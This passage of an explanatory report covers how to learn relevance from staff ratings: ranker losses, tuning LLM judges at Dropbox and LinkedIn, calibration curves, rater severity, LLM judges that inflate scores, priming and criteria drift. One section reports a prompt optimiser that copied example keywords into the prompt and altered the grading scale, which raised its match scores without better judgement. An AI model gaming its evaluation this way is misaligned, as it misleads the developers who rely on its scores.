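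The labels do not have to be very good. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) used 2,000 decisions by junior lawyers to train a related classifier on documents about the opioid industry. A subject expert rejected 61 per cent of the documents that the lawyers had accepted. Even so, the classifier agreed with the expert slightly more than the lawyers did. The documents that the classifier and the expert both accepted made up 36 per cent of those that either accepted, against 32 per cent for the lawyers and the expert.

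A commercial generative AI tool had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert on a strict setting and 0.28 on a loose one. These figures come from a single case in which the expert found only 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, so they are too limited to show which approach is better. They do suggest that the older approach remains competitive. It also needs very little computing time, as training and scoring took 8 seconds on ordinary hardware once the documents were in numerical form.

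### Training a ranker on grades

Grades can be used to train a ranker because, unlike accept/reject decisions, they show which of two accepted items mattered more. Training adjusts the ranker's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the grades, so the developer's choice of loss function determines what counts as a mistake.

Ebrahimi, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Order*, set out the two basic kinds. A pointwise loss treats each item on its own. If an item's grade is y and the ranker's score for it is s, the usual pointwise loss for numerical grades is the squared error:

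(y − s)²

A pairwise loss compares two items with different grades. If item 1 has the higher grade, and the ranker gives the two items scores of s₁ and s₂, a common version is:

ln(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

This is small when item 1 scores well above item 2, and it grows when item 2 overtakes it.

The two losses can favour different rankers. Suppose staff gave a regulator's annex five stars and a magazine article four:

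| | Score for annex | Score for article | Order | Total pointwise loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker A | 3.4 | 3.2 | Right | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Ranker B | 4.4 | 4.6 | Wrong | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Pointwise training selects ranker B because its scores are much closer to the star ratings, even though it puts the article first. Pairwise training selects ranker A. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) also criticises pointwise methods for ignoring relative order, which is what a ranking is for.

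Pairwise training considers only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so the scores may have no fixed meaning, which is a problem when applying a cut-off. The institute shortlists items that score above 0.7, which suits pointwise training, but it chooses the top ten by order alone.

A ranking system normally compares items only within a group. XGBoost, a widely used free program that builds rankers out of many small decision trees, groups items by search query and skips pairs with equal grades, according to its manual, *Learning to Rank*. The institute has no search query for its morning email, but it could treat each person's ratings on each day as a group. The ranker would then learn the same order from a strict rater who gives two items three stars and one star as from a generous rater who gives them five and three.

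Ten items make 45 pairs. If a rater accepts nine items and rejects one, only nine pairs have different labels and can be used for training. An even split gives 25. If the rater uses stars and gives each of the five grades to two items, 40 pairs differ. Grades can therefore supply many more comparisons from the same ten items, but some will be close to noise because people are inconsistent in the middle of the scale.

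Both losses count a mistake at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top, though readers care mostly about the top. By default, XGBoost therefore gives more weight to pairs whose order more strongly affects a measure that favours the top positions. For small sets of ratings, its documentation recommends either this or the plain pairwise loss, with pairs drawn at random from the whole list.

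A ranker can also use information beyond the text, such as an item's source, age or length. "Relevant" then means whatever combination of features best reproduces the raters' order. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a model with enough adjustable weights can fit the same training data in different ways. Two rankers could therefore put everything the institute's staff have rated in the same order but rank new items differently, so retraining may move items unrelated to any recent rating.

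More labels would narrow the choice, but thirty people with other work to do can't supply them. Dropbox trains its ranker on hundreds of thousands of labels, sometimes millions, and people write only a small fraction.

### Using ratings to tune an LLM judge

Dropbox Dash searches a company's documents and messages and answers questions from them. Meyerzon (2026), in *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, describes how Dropbox trains the tool's ranker. A small group of people grade how well documents match searches, from 1 to 5. Developers use those grades to tune an LLM judge, mostly by changing its prompt, which contains the instructions and rubric. Once the judge's grades match the human grades well enough, it labels a far larger set of documents, and developers train an XGBoost ranker on those labels. The ranker handles live searches because the judge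 is too slow for them.

The measure of agreement is squared error. If a person gives a document 5 and the judge gives it 4, the error is 1. If the judge gives it 1, the error is 16, the largest possible, so one such miss counts as much as sixteen misses by a single grade.

Meyerzon puts the gain at a hundredfold, so 300 human grades would become 30,000 labels. This also multiplies any mistakes in the grades. If the institute's graders all mark down consultation papers because they find them dull, the judge will probably learn to do the same, and the ranker will then train on thousands of labels with that fault.

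Dropbox selects documents for human review that people clicked on although the judge gave them low grades, and ones that people consistently skipped although the judge graded them highly. Clicks are poor evidence of relevance, but Dropbox uses them here only to choose what gets reviewed. The judge makes more errors on these documents than it would on a random sample, so Dropbox can't use them to estimate the judge's overall error rate.

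Some of the judge's errors come from missing context. At Dropbox, "diet sprite" is an internal performance-management tool, but a model without that context will interpret it as a soft drink. Dropbox gave its judge tools for looking up such terms before grading. The institute's judge would need similar tools to look up the nicknames of bills and committees.

#### Letting software rewrite the prompt

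Rewriting a prompt by hand is slow, and a small change can have bad effects elsewhere. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes automating the work with DSPy, an open-source program for improving prompts. DSPy runs the judge on examples that people have graded and, for each disagreement, records whether the judge scored too high or too low and by how much. It adds the grader's written reason and the judge's explanation, uses these notes to revise the prompt, and tests the result.

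The written reasons supply some of the information that a bare rating lacks. For example, a two-star rating with the note "out of date" points to a particular change.

Dropbox needed this because it wanted to move from OpenAI's o3 to the cheaper gpt-oss-120b, and the prompt it had written for o3 worked less well on the new model. The new prompt cut the normalised error, a version of squared error on a scale from 0 to 100, from 8.83 to 4.86. If Dropbox normalises by the largest possible error, the typical gap between judge and human fell from about 1.2 grades to 0.9. Some of that gain came from fixing the mismatch between the old prompt and the new model. Adapting the judge took one or two days instead of one or two weeks.

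In early trials, the optimiser copied keywords, user names and whole phrases from the examples into the prompt. The judge's scores improved on those examples but not on others. This is overfitting, in which a system learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern. For example, a prompt with the line "give the aviation regulator's reports a 5" could reproduce the institute's ratings for last month but be useless for rating next month's items. Some of the optimiser's prompts also changed the grading scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. Wang and Meyerzon had to add instructions that explicitly forbade copying from the examples and changing the scale.

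Another of their tests shows how an error figure can improve while a model's judgement gets worse. A much smaller model, gemma-3-12b, at first returned 358 of its 856 answers in a format that other software couldn't read, and Dropbox counted those as completely wrong. After optimisation only nine were unreadable, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. But if each unreadable answer counted as an error of 100, the average error on the readable ones rose from about 9 to about 16. The later average includes many examples for which the model's answers had been unreadable before, and those may have been harder. Even so, better formatting could account for all of the improvement. Wang and Meyerzon decided that the model was too weak for their most important uses.

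Dropbox allowed only small changes to the o3 judge, which several other systems already relied on. People explained the judge's errors and turned each explanation into a one-line rule, and the optimiser could only choose which rules to include. One rule took at least a point off documents more than a year old, unless they were clearly "evergreen". Anyone can read and dispute a rule like that, but it affects every old document, even if it began with a complaint about one. At the institute, it might lower the score of a five-year-old ruling that is still binding, depending on how the judge applies "evergreen".

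#### Agreement can rise from either side

LinkedIn tunes its judge with a few hundred expert-graded examples and a written policy on what counts as relevant. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between the judge's and the experts' grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.67 to 0.77 over four rounds of changes. The first round raised kappa to 0.71 by correcting the experts' grades, because the judge had often found evidence deep in long documents that the experts had missed.

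Experts checked those corrections, so the new grades are probably better. But checking human grades only where the judge disagrees will miss any errors that humans and the judge both make, and agreement will rise whether or not their shared view is right.

There can also be more steps between the ratings and the output. In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) describe tuning a set of judges on human grades and then using those judges to rewrite the prompt of Dash's chat assistant. Incomplete answers fell by 26 per cent. They also warn that weak evaluations can lead to "brittle improvements". Each added step makes the result depend more on the original grades.

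In Dash, a few people grade results, developers tune an LLM judge to match those grades, and a ranker learns from the judge's labels. Each step can introduce errors into what counts as "relevant". The institute could skip the last step. Dropbox needs a fast ranker because people are waiting for search results, but the institute has all night to score 400 items, so an LLM judge can score them directly. The institute's ranker, trained on staff ratings, would then provide a second opinion, and items on which it and the judge disagree would be good ones for people to review.

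### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in how many ratings they need and in how easily someone can check and reverse a change.

| Method | Ratings needed | Time to take effect | Inspecting a change | Undoing a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocchio's method | About 15 | Immediate | Easy with word weights, very hard with embeddings | Restore the old query |
| Continuous active learning | One relevant item to start, then dozens to thousands | Seconds to retrain | Possible if the classifier uses words | Delete the ratings and retrain |
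| Ranker trained on grades | Usually thousands or more | At the next scheduled training | Hard, except by comparing results | Restore the old ranker |
| LLM judge tuned on grades | A few hundred | Hours to days | Easy to read, hard to predict | Restore the old prompt, then relabel and retrain any ranker that used it |

A few hundred ratings can be enough to train a useful classifier if they all concern one subject. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that small classifiers trained on 64 to 256 human judgements about a single topic matched people's judgements better than LLM judges did. The institute rates about 2,500 items a year. If these are spread evenly across twelve subjects, each subject gets about 200 ratings, which is enough to train such a classifier. A subject that came up last week would have only a handful of ratings, so an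 LLM judge with a clear rubric is the better choice for it.

Fast updates are useful when priorities change, but they also give a bad day's ratings more influence. If a system updates the query after 15 ratings, one irritable person could change what it selects within a morning. The institute could collect ratings for a week before updating the query with little loss, because few of its subjects change faster than that.

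A change that is easy to read can still have effects that are hard to predict. The institute's research director could approve a new line in the judge's prompt without foreseeing which items it would affect. The simplest check, which works for all four methods, is to score last month's items with both the old and the new version and read the ones that crossed the cut-off. Jumani and Meyerzon do something similar with the chat assistant by running each new prompt and the current one on the same past conversations.

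LinkedIn has its judge grade attributes such as job title and location separately, then combines the grades with fixed weights. When a result looks wrong, Le and colleagues can see which attribute caused it. They also prefer grades to pairwise comparisons because LinkedIn can act on each grade, giving prominence to results graded 3 or 4 and hiding those graded 0 or 1.

If a faulty update to the filter runs for a month, staff spend that month rating the items it selected, and those ratings stay in the training data even after the institute restores the old version. To find and remove them, the institute has to record which version of the filter chose each item, as well as who rated it and when.

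## Calibration: making scores and ratings mean the same thing

The policy institute shortlists items that score above 0.7. That score does not necessarily mean an item has a 70 per cent chance of being relevant, although staff could easily read it that way. Pairwise training teaches a ranker only the order of items, and an LLM judge required to give a number between 0 and 1 will produce one whether or not it corresponds to a probability.

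Calibration is the match between a score and what it is supposed to mean. A filter's scores are calibrated if staff accept 70 per cent of the items that score 0.7, 40 per cent of those that score 0.4, and so on. Raters are calibrated with one another if they mean the same thing by each grade. A strict rater and a lenient one don't, because the first might give three stars to an item that the second would give four. The cut-off is calibrated to staff time if about as many items pass it as staff can read. These are separate problems, so a filter could predict every acceptance correctly and still send staff forty items when they have time to read only ten.

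### Good order, wrong numbers

Suppose a new version of the institute's filter gives the day's 20 relevant items scores between 0.55 and 0.65, and the other 380 items scores below 0.5. The ranking is perfect, so all ten items in the morning email are relevant. But the shortlist is empty, because nothing scores above 0.7.

Conversely, a filter that gives every item a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, because 20 out of 400 is 5 per cent, but useless for choosing between them. AUC, the measure on which DoorDash's ranker did badly, depends only on the order of the scores. It would be a perfect 1 for the filter with the empty shortlist and 0.5 for the one that scores everything the same.

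### A reliability table

A reliability table groups items by score and compares each group's average score with the share that people found relevant. For the institute's original filter, on a day with 20 relevant items out of 400, it might look like this:

| Score | Items | Average score | Relevant items | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and above | 12 | 0.92 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 13 | 0.77 | 5 | 38% |
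| 0.4 to 0.7 | 35 | 0.52 | 4 | 11% |
| Below 0.4 | 340 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.3% |

The groups are in the right order, but the scores are too high in all of them. If the scores were true probabilities, the sum of all 400 would be the expected number of relevant items. The sum is about 66, but only 20 items are relevant.

One day's figures are too few to rely on. With 5 relevant items out of 13, the true share could plausibly be from 18 to 64 per cent. Twenty similar days would narrow that range to about 33 to 44 per cent. Someone would also have to read a sample of low-scoring items to fill in the bottom rows, since the email never includes those items.

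Developers often reduce such a table to the average gap between score and result, weighted by the number of items. Here that average is about 0.12, which hides a gap of 0.39 just above the cut-off. More than half of the 0.12 comes from the 340 items that nobody was going to read.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The usual repair is to leave the filter alone and convert its scores afterwards. Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve:

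probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))

A program chooses a and b to fit the observed results as closely as possible. For the four rows above, a is about −6.52 and b about 8.38. An item that scores 0.7 has a 34 per cent chance of being relevant, and the cut-off would have to be 0.88 for an item at that score to have a 70 per cent chance. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit every row. It gives 48 per cent for the second group, where the observed share was 38 per cent.

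Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It takes the observed shares and merges neighbouring groups wherever they are out of order. Suppose a month's ratings for the second group break down as follows:

| Score | Items | Relevant items | Observed share | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 90 | 27 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 90 | 40 | 44% | 43% |
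| 0.80 to 0.85 | 80 | 33 | 41% | 43% |

This can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more ratings, because with only a few, the steps mostly reflect chance. The institute should probably start with the logistic version.

Neither method moves a lower-scoring item above a higher-scoring one, so recalibrating the whole filter doesn't change the morning email, apart from ties. Recalibration helps where the score itself matters, as it does for the cut-off and when the institute combines its ranker with its LLM judge. Averaging their scores makes little sense if 0.6 is high for one and ordinary for the other. But using separate curves for different kinds of item, such as court rulings and news stories, can change the order.

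### Strict and lenient raters

All of this assumes that an accept or a star means the same whoever gives it. The simplest correction for severity compares each rater with everyone else on the same items:

corrected rating = rating − (rater's average − everyone's average)

Suppose the staff average 3.0 stars on a set of items, while a strict colleague averages 2.4 and a lenient one 3.4. Correcting for these differences raises the strict colleague's three stars to 3.6 and lowers the lenient colleague's four stars to 3.6.

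Raters have to be compared on the same items, because someone who rates only the best items will have a high average without being lenient, and correcting for that would mark down good material. Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. Dividing each person's corrected ratings by their usual spread adjusts for this, but requires estimating a second number for each person.

A dozen ratings are too few to estimate either number reliably. If a person's stars typically differ from the item's average by about 1.2, in either direction, their average over 12 items has a margin of error of about 0.7, so the strict colleague's shortfall of 0.6 could easily be luck. After 120 ratings, the margin is about 0.2.

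Statisticians handle this by shrinking the correction when there is little evidence for it:

correction = observed difference × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings, and k is larger when individual ratings are noisier and smaller when raters' true severity varies more. If the spread of true severity among staff is about 0.4 stars, k is 9. The strict colleague's ratings then go up by 0.34 stars after 12 ratings and by 0.56 after 120.

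Accept-or-reject ratings have the same problem. Someone who has accepted 9 items out of 12 might have a long-run acceptance rate anywhere between 47 and 91 per cent. Fitting a personal logistic curve to so few ratings can also fail. If the nine accepted items are the nine highest-scoring, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and every new item gets a probability of practically 0 or 1.

### Matching the cut-off to the time available

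Suppose a careful reader needs three minutes for each item. The institute's day then divides up like this:

| Where the items are | Items | Relevant items | Reading time | Minutes per relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning email | 10 | 9 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Rest of the shortlist | 15 | 6 | 45 minutes | 8 |
| Scores from 0.4 to 0.7 | 35 | 4 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 26 |
| Scores below 0.4 | 340 | 1 | 17 hours | 1,020 |

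The fifteen items on the web page look like the institute's missed opportunity that would take the least staff time to use. Six are relevant, and if the thirty staff took turns reading the page, each would spend 45 minutes on it every six weeks.

With calibrated probabilities, the institute can also calculate a cut-off from staff time. An item is worth reading if its chance of being relevant, multiplied by the value of a relevant item in minutes, exceeds the time it takes to read. If finding a relevant item is worth 20 minutes of someone's time and reading an item takes three, the cut-off should be 15 per cent, which is a score of about 0.57 on the filter's original scale. The 20 minutes is a guess, but staff can discuss it more usefully than whether 0.7 feels like the right cut-off.

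The institute shortlists every item that scores above a fixed cut-off, so reading time varies, and a busy news day might put sixty items on the list. Its email holds a fixed number of items, so quality varies, and on a quiet day the tenth may not be worth opening. Using both limits is sensible, provided that somebody reads the shortlisted items that don't make the email.

### The Unjournal's 353 decisions

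The Unjournal's filter suggests papers for independent evaluation and scores them more on whether they are worth evaluating than on their topic. The Unjournal (2026) explains on the filter's public page that a score from 0 to 100 reflects the expected value of commissioning an evaluation, and that a prominent but flawed paper may outscore a rigorous but obscure one. AI models grade each paper from 0 to 10 on five criteria, whose weights depend on whether the paper is prominent.

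Three invented papers show the effect: a flawed paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose working papers are widely read; the same paper by an unknown author; and a rigorous paper by an unknown author. The totals assume that the score is just the weighted sum multiplied by ten.

| Criterion | Weight if prominent | Weight if less prominent | Flawed, NBER | Flawed, unknown author | Rigorous, unknown author |
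|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision relevance | 40% | 30% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Timing | 25% | 15% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Real-world influence | 20% | 20% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Methodological potential | 10% | 25% | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Prominence | 5% | 10% | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score** | | | **80** | **63.5** | **76** |

The flawed NBER paper gets 7 for method because, under the rubric, the AI must give a prominent, decision-relevant paper at least 7 and leave quality to the evaluators. Papers that score 75 or more are in the "prioritize now" band, those from 50 to 74 are for monitoring, those from 25 to 49 are low priority, and the rest are out of scope. So the same flawed paper is a strong candidate if it comes from the NBER but only a borderline one if its author is unknown. This is reasonable if the aim is to check work that people already rely on, but it would seem strange to readers who took the score as a measure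 of quality.

The Unjournal calibrates these scores against 353 of its team's past decisions and applies corrections by field. If the AI scored animal welfare papers eight points lower than the team did, a correction could add eight points. But 353 decisions spread evenly over eight fields would give only about 44 per field. If the gap between AI and human scores typically varies by 20 points from paper to paper, the average gap for a field has a margin of error of about six points, so an eight-point correction would probably reflect a real difference, but a four-point one might not.

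Checking the calibrated filter against past decisions, ideally ones that nobody used to adjust it, can show whether it reproduces the team's judgement but not whether that judgement was right. If the team used to undervalue a field, correcting the AI to match the team's decisions will preserve the mistake.

The team's decisions are also a skewed sample, because the team mostly judged papers that someone had thought worth suggesting, while the filter scans whole feeds of new research. Suppose that 80 per cent of worthwhile papers and 20 per cent of the rest score 75 or more. If 40 per cent of suggested papers are worthwhile, 73 per cent of those scoring 75 or more will be worthwhile. If only 5 per cent of papers in a raw feed are worthwhile, the figure falls to 17 per cent, although the filter is just as good at telling papers apart.

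This may be one reason why The Unjournal warned at launch that many suggestions were mediocre. Another is that the AI seems to have received only abstracts and publication details. Adjusting the scores after comparing them with 353 decisions also doesn't guarantee a good match.

People still make the final choice. Someone suggests a paper and rates it from 0 to 100, then a second team member rates it without seeing the first rating. If the average is at least 65, the group for that field votes. The Unjournal has since added a quick mode, in which people rate papers on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus.

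The Unjournal blends human and AI ratings in an ad hoc way. A more principled method would give more weight to whichever source makes smaller errors. If the AI is typically off by 20 points and a human by 15, and their errors are unrelated, the human should get about 64 per cent of the weight. An AI score of 50 and a human rating of 80 would then give 69. To use this method, The Unjournal would need to know how large those errors are and decide how many points a single plus is worth. It seems better to say openly that a weighting is rough than to present it as exact.

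*Just Ask the Model* compares AI evaluations with human evaluations that The Unjournal commissions. It treats the human evaluations as a "high-quality but noisy reference signal, not ground truth", because paid experts still vary substantially even when they use a structured rubric.

### LLM judges that grade too high

An LLM judge can be too lenient, just as a person can. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models grade passages from two TREC collections, for 2019 and 2020, and compared the results with human grades. The scale ran from 0 for "non-relevant" to 3 for "perfectly relevant". On the 2019 collection, the models gave far more grades that were too high than too low:

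| Model | Too high | Too low | Average difference from human grade | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 8% | +0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 12% | +0.56 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 10% | +0.56 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 47% | 10% | +0.46 | 0.22 |

The results for 2020 were similar. Most errors were mild, with irrelevant passages getting a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. When the models could only answer yes or no, they overrated between 19 and 45 per cent of passages across the two collections. Some of the imbalance comes from the scale, since the models could only err upwards on passages that people graded 0.

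The models' confidence didn't help identify their errors. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the grade it chose, and on average this was almost as high for passages the model wrongly called relevant as for those it correctly called relevant. The institute therefore couldn't use a judge's confidence in place of human ratings when building a reliability table.

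Yu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of passages and asked them to choose the better one, then swapped the order and asked again. The choice changed with the order for 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When it didn't change, it was right 85 to 93 per cent of the time. The models seldom chose the worse passage in both orders, but they often couldn't tell which was better.

If people give an average of 1.1 to the items that a judge grades 2, the institute can recalibrate by treating the judge's 2 as 1.1, and its shortlist will shrink to a sensible size. But the good and bad items that got a 2 will still have the same score, and separating them requires a better judge or a better rubric.

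Length affected the grades as well. Grades fell when another model summarised passages without changing their meaning, and tended to rise when it expanded passages that had started with low grades. At the institute, a two-line notice of a consultation deadline could rank below a long report that contains less information. Separate calibration curves for short and long items would correct some of this.

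These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the best current models are far more capable, so the size of the inflation is weak evidence of how lenient a judge the institute chose today would be. Nobody had tuned them to particular raters either, as Dropbox did with its judge, whose grades were typically within about one grade of people's. Checking for leniency takes little effort, however, because a few hundred items that people have already graded are enough to show a bias of half a grade.

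### Judging worth

Good LLM judges can agree well with people about whether a document is on topic or matches a search. LinkedIn's judge reached a kappa of 0.77 with its experts. LLM judges have done much worse at deciding whether something is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Guessing would score 50 per cent on average, but with so few pairs it could score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent by luck. The other models all scored within that range, the lowest at about 41 per cent.

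The human figure took a lot of work to reach. Ten researchers graded 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each one. They graded alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their grades. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of people outside that discussion:

| Preferences included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
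| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, with grades at least two points apart | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance. On the forum LessWrong, one of the *TASTE* researchers accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than two researchers who have talked to each other. The models had no discussion, and the final pairs are ones on which a researcher had a firm and clear preference.

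Differences in how strictly people grade also affect the 77 per cent figure. For many pairs, no outside researcher had graded both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared grades from two different people. If a strict grader gave the first proposal a 3 and a lenient grader gave the second a 4, the second would rank higher even if both graders would have preferred the first. Baig and colleagues think this makes the estimate slightly low. On the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had graded both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

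Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. The rubric told graders not to focus on how well it did so, but some of the models' errors came from judging that instead of the proposal's worth. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that 42 per cent of their predictions rested on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent.

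The institute's judge could make the same mistake if its prompt opens with a description of the drone team's work and then asks how valuable an article is. It might be better to ask about topic and value separately, and to leave the description out of the value question where possible.

None of this shows that AI has poor research judgement in general. The only standard in *TASTE* was other people's opinions, and people disagreed for reasons that more intelligence might not resolve. Baig and colleagues attribute 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations about what would work and 21 per cent to different views of what matters. Another 17 per cent came from someone misreading the proposal, which a conversation can fix.

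This supports calibrating the institute's judge of worth on a small set of carefully discussed ratings, with each rater's confidence recorded. In *TASTE*, each proposal took about ten minutes, including the discussion. At that rate, two people would each need about 17 hours to rate 100 items, which the institute could manage once or twice a year.

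## Calibration drift: how the meaning of a score changes over time

Suppose the policy institute's scores matched its staff's decisions in January but no longer do in September. Refitting the calibration curve to September's ratings may or may not help, depending on why the scores and decisions stopped matching. If staff have unintentionally become harsher, the new curve builds their harshness into the cut-off. If a new version of the LLM judge can no longer separate good items from bad, the new curve makes a worse filter look well calibrated.

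Any of five things could have changed: how strictly staff rate, what they consider relevant, the mix of incoming items, the events those items describe, or the model and prompt that produce the scores.

### How strictly people rate

People judge an item partly by comparing it with the ones they have just seen, an effect researchers call threshold priming. An ordinary item gets a higher grade after a run of poor items than after a run of excellent ones.

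*The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the documents people judge first affect how they grade later ones. Each of the 82 participants judged about 20 opening documents, then a second set that was the same for everyone. The opening documents were highly relevant for one group, moderately relevant for another and irrelevant for a third. The group that started with irrelevant documents graded the second set more generously than the others did. Seeing documents of varied quality helped people calibrate their grading, so the researchers recommend showing new assessors a mixture early on.

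Starting with twenty irrelevant documents in a row is extreme, and the participants knew little about the topics. Staff who know their subject may be harder to sway. Participants also graded inconsistently in general, repeating their earlier grade only about half the time when they saw three documents again at the end.

The order of the institute's morning email could have a similar effect. The filter puts the best item first, so staff read the tenth item after nine better ones and may rate it lower as a result. A ranker trained on those ratings would then underrate borderline items. Since everyone gets the same ten items, the institute could randomise their order for each person. Priming would still affect individual ratings, but it would no longer consistently lower the ratings of the same items.

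Assessors' standards may also shift over a longer stretch of work, and TREC's archives happen to include data that can test this. Its collections contain many near-identical documents, such as reissued news stories and copies of web pages, and the same assessor often judged both copies. In *Relatively Relevant*, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) reasoned that if an assessor's standard was moving, different verdicts on two copies should be more common when the copies were judged far apart, whereas random slips should be equally common at any distance. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, extended the comparison to five sets of documents, measuring the gap as the number of documents between the two copies in the judging order.

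| Collection | Pairs with different verdicts | Average gap, same verdict | Average gap, different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, TREC-1 to 3 | 15% | 64 | 79 |
| News, TREC-6 | 16% | 32 | 133 |
| News, TREC-7 and 8 | 19% | 61 | 83 |
| Web pages | 17% | 207 | 457 |
| US government web pages | 19% | 131 | 213 |

The percentages cover only pairs in which the assessor called at least one copy relevant. In every collection, the gap was larger for pairs that received different verdicts, although the difference in the first and third collections could be due to chance.

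Sanderson and colleagues took their results as strong evidence that an assessor's view of relevance changes over time. But the results could also be explained by memory. An assessor who recognises a document from half an hour ago can repeat their earlier rating, and this gets harder as they see more documents, even if their standard hasn't changed. The cause matters because forgetting adds noise in both directions, while a changing standard can push all the ratings one way, which averaging doesn't correct.

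#### Priming in LLM judges

An LLM judge can also show threshold priming when a single prompt contains a batch of items. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 20 trials on each of ten search topics from a TREC collection. In each trial, the judge graded the same passages in two batches. People had graded these shared passages 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. One batch opened with passages that people had graded 0, and the other with passages they had graded 3. When each batch had four opening passages followed by the four shared ones, GPT-4 gave the shared passages significantly higher grades after the passages graded 0 on nine of the ten topics. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each did so on eight.

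Chen and colleagues summarise this as happening with every model and batch length, but their detailed results are less uniform. The larger Llama model's grades for eight shared passages did not differ significantly when four opening passages came first. With eight opening passages, it graded the shared ones slightly higher after the good opening. GPT-4 also gave higher grades after the good opening on a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation.

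In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the prompt would shrink the gap between the two openings. They told GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models to judge passages as people with particular personalities would, using 49 topics and eight set-ups that varied the batch length and the quality of the shared passages. A calm personality reduced the gap in six of the eight set-ups for each model. An agreeable one reduced it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5.

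A smaller gap does not mean better judgement, because a judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming at all. The follow-up did not test whether any personality made the grades more accurate. Both experiments also used models far behind current ones, so the strength of the effect today is uncertain.

The institute can avoid the problem by giving its judge one item per prompt, because nothing carries over between calls. For 400 items a night, the extra cost should be small. Where items have to share a prompt, clearer instructions may help. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the judge to imagine a perfect answer at +5 and a completely off-topic one at −5, then score each document on that fixed scale regardless of what else is in the batch. An easy way to check whether the judge is following this instruction is to shuffle the batch and score it again.

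### What raters think counts

A rater can stay just as strict and still change their mind about what makes an item relevant. Criteria drift is a change in raters' standards caused by rating itself. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named it in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for checking such models' output.

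A model had picked out and described up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good answer, many suggested by EvalGen, and gave the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen then selected the automatic checks that best matched their votes. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. Five wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept a list if most of its items were proper nouns. Another couldn't decide whether an answer should include Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag,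 and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several participants went back and changed earlier votes.

#### Error or learning?

This drift can reasonably be called error. The two participants relaxed the proper-noun rule after seeing how often the model broke it, so their standard moved towards what the model produced. Similarly, if the institute's filter keeps sending press summaries of court rulings and seldom the rulings themselves, staff might come to accept the summaries, even though they are no better a basis for advice than they were in January. In that case the earlier ratings are better, and the institute should keep them, remind staff of the original rubric, and either collect the later ratings again or correct them.

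A rater's standard can also improve over time, because nobody can write down in advance everything that matters. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as common mistakes emerge. A drone specialist who has rated fifty consultation papers may notice that the annexes usually contain the figures that decide the question. Her new standard is closer to the institute's underlying goal, but her old rejections of annexes still train the filter to make a mistake she no longer makes. In that case, the institute should re-rate the old items or at least stop training on them.

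Shankar and colleagues lean towards learning as the explanation. They doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, but forty minutes with nine people is not enough to establish that. Such adaptation also seems consistent with either explanation, since it is what happened in the proper-noun case.

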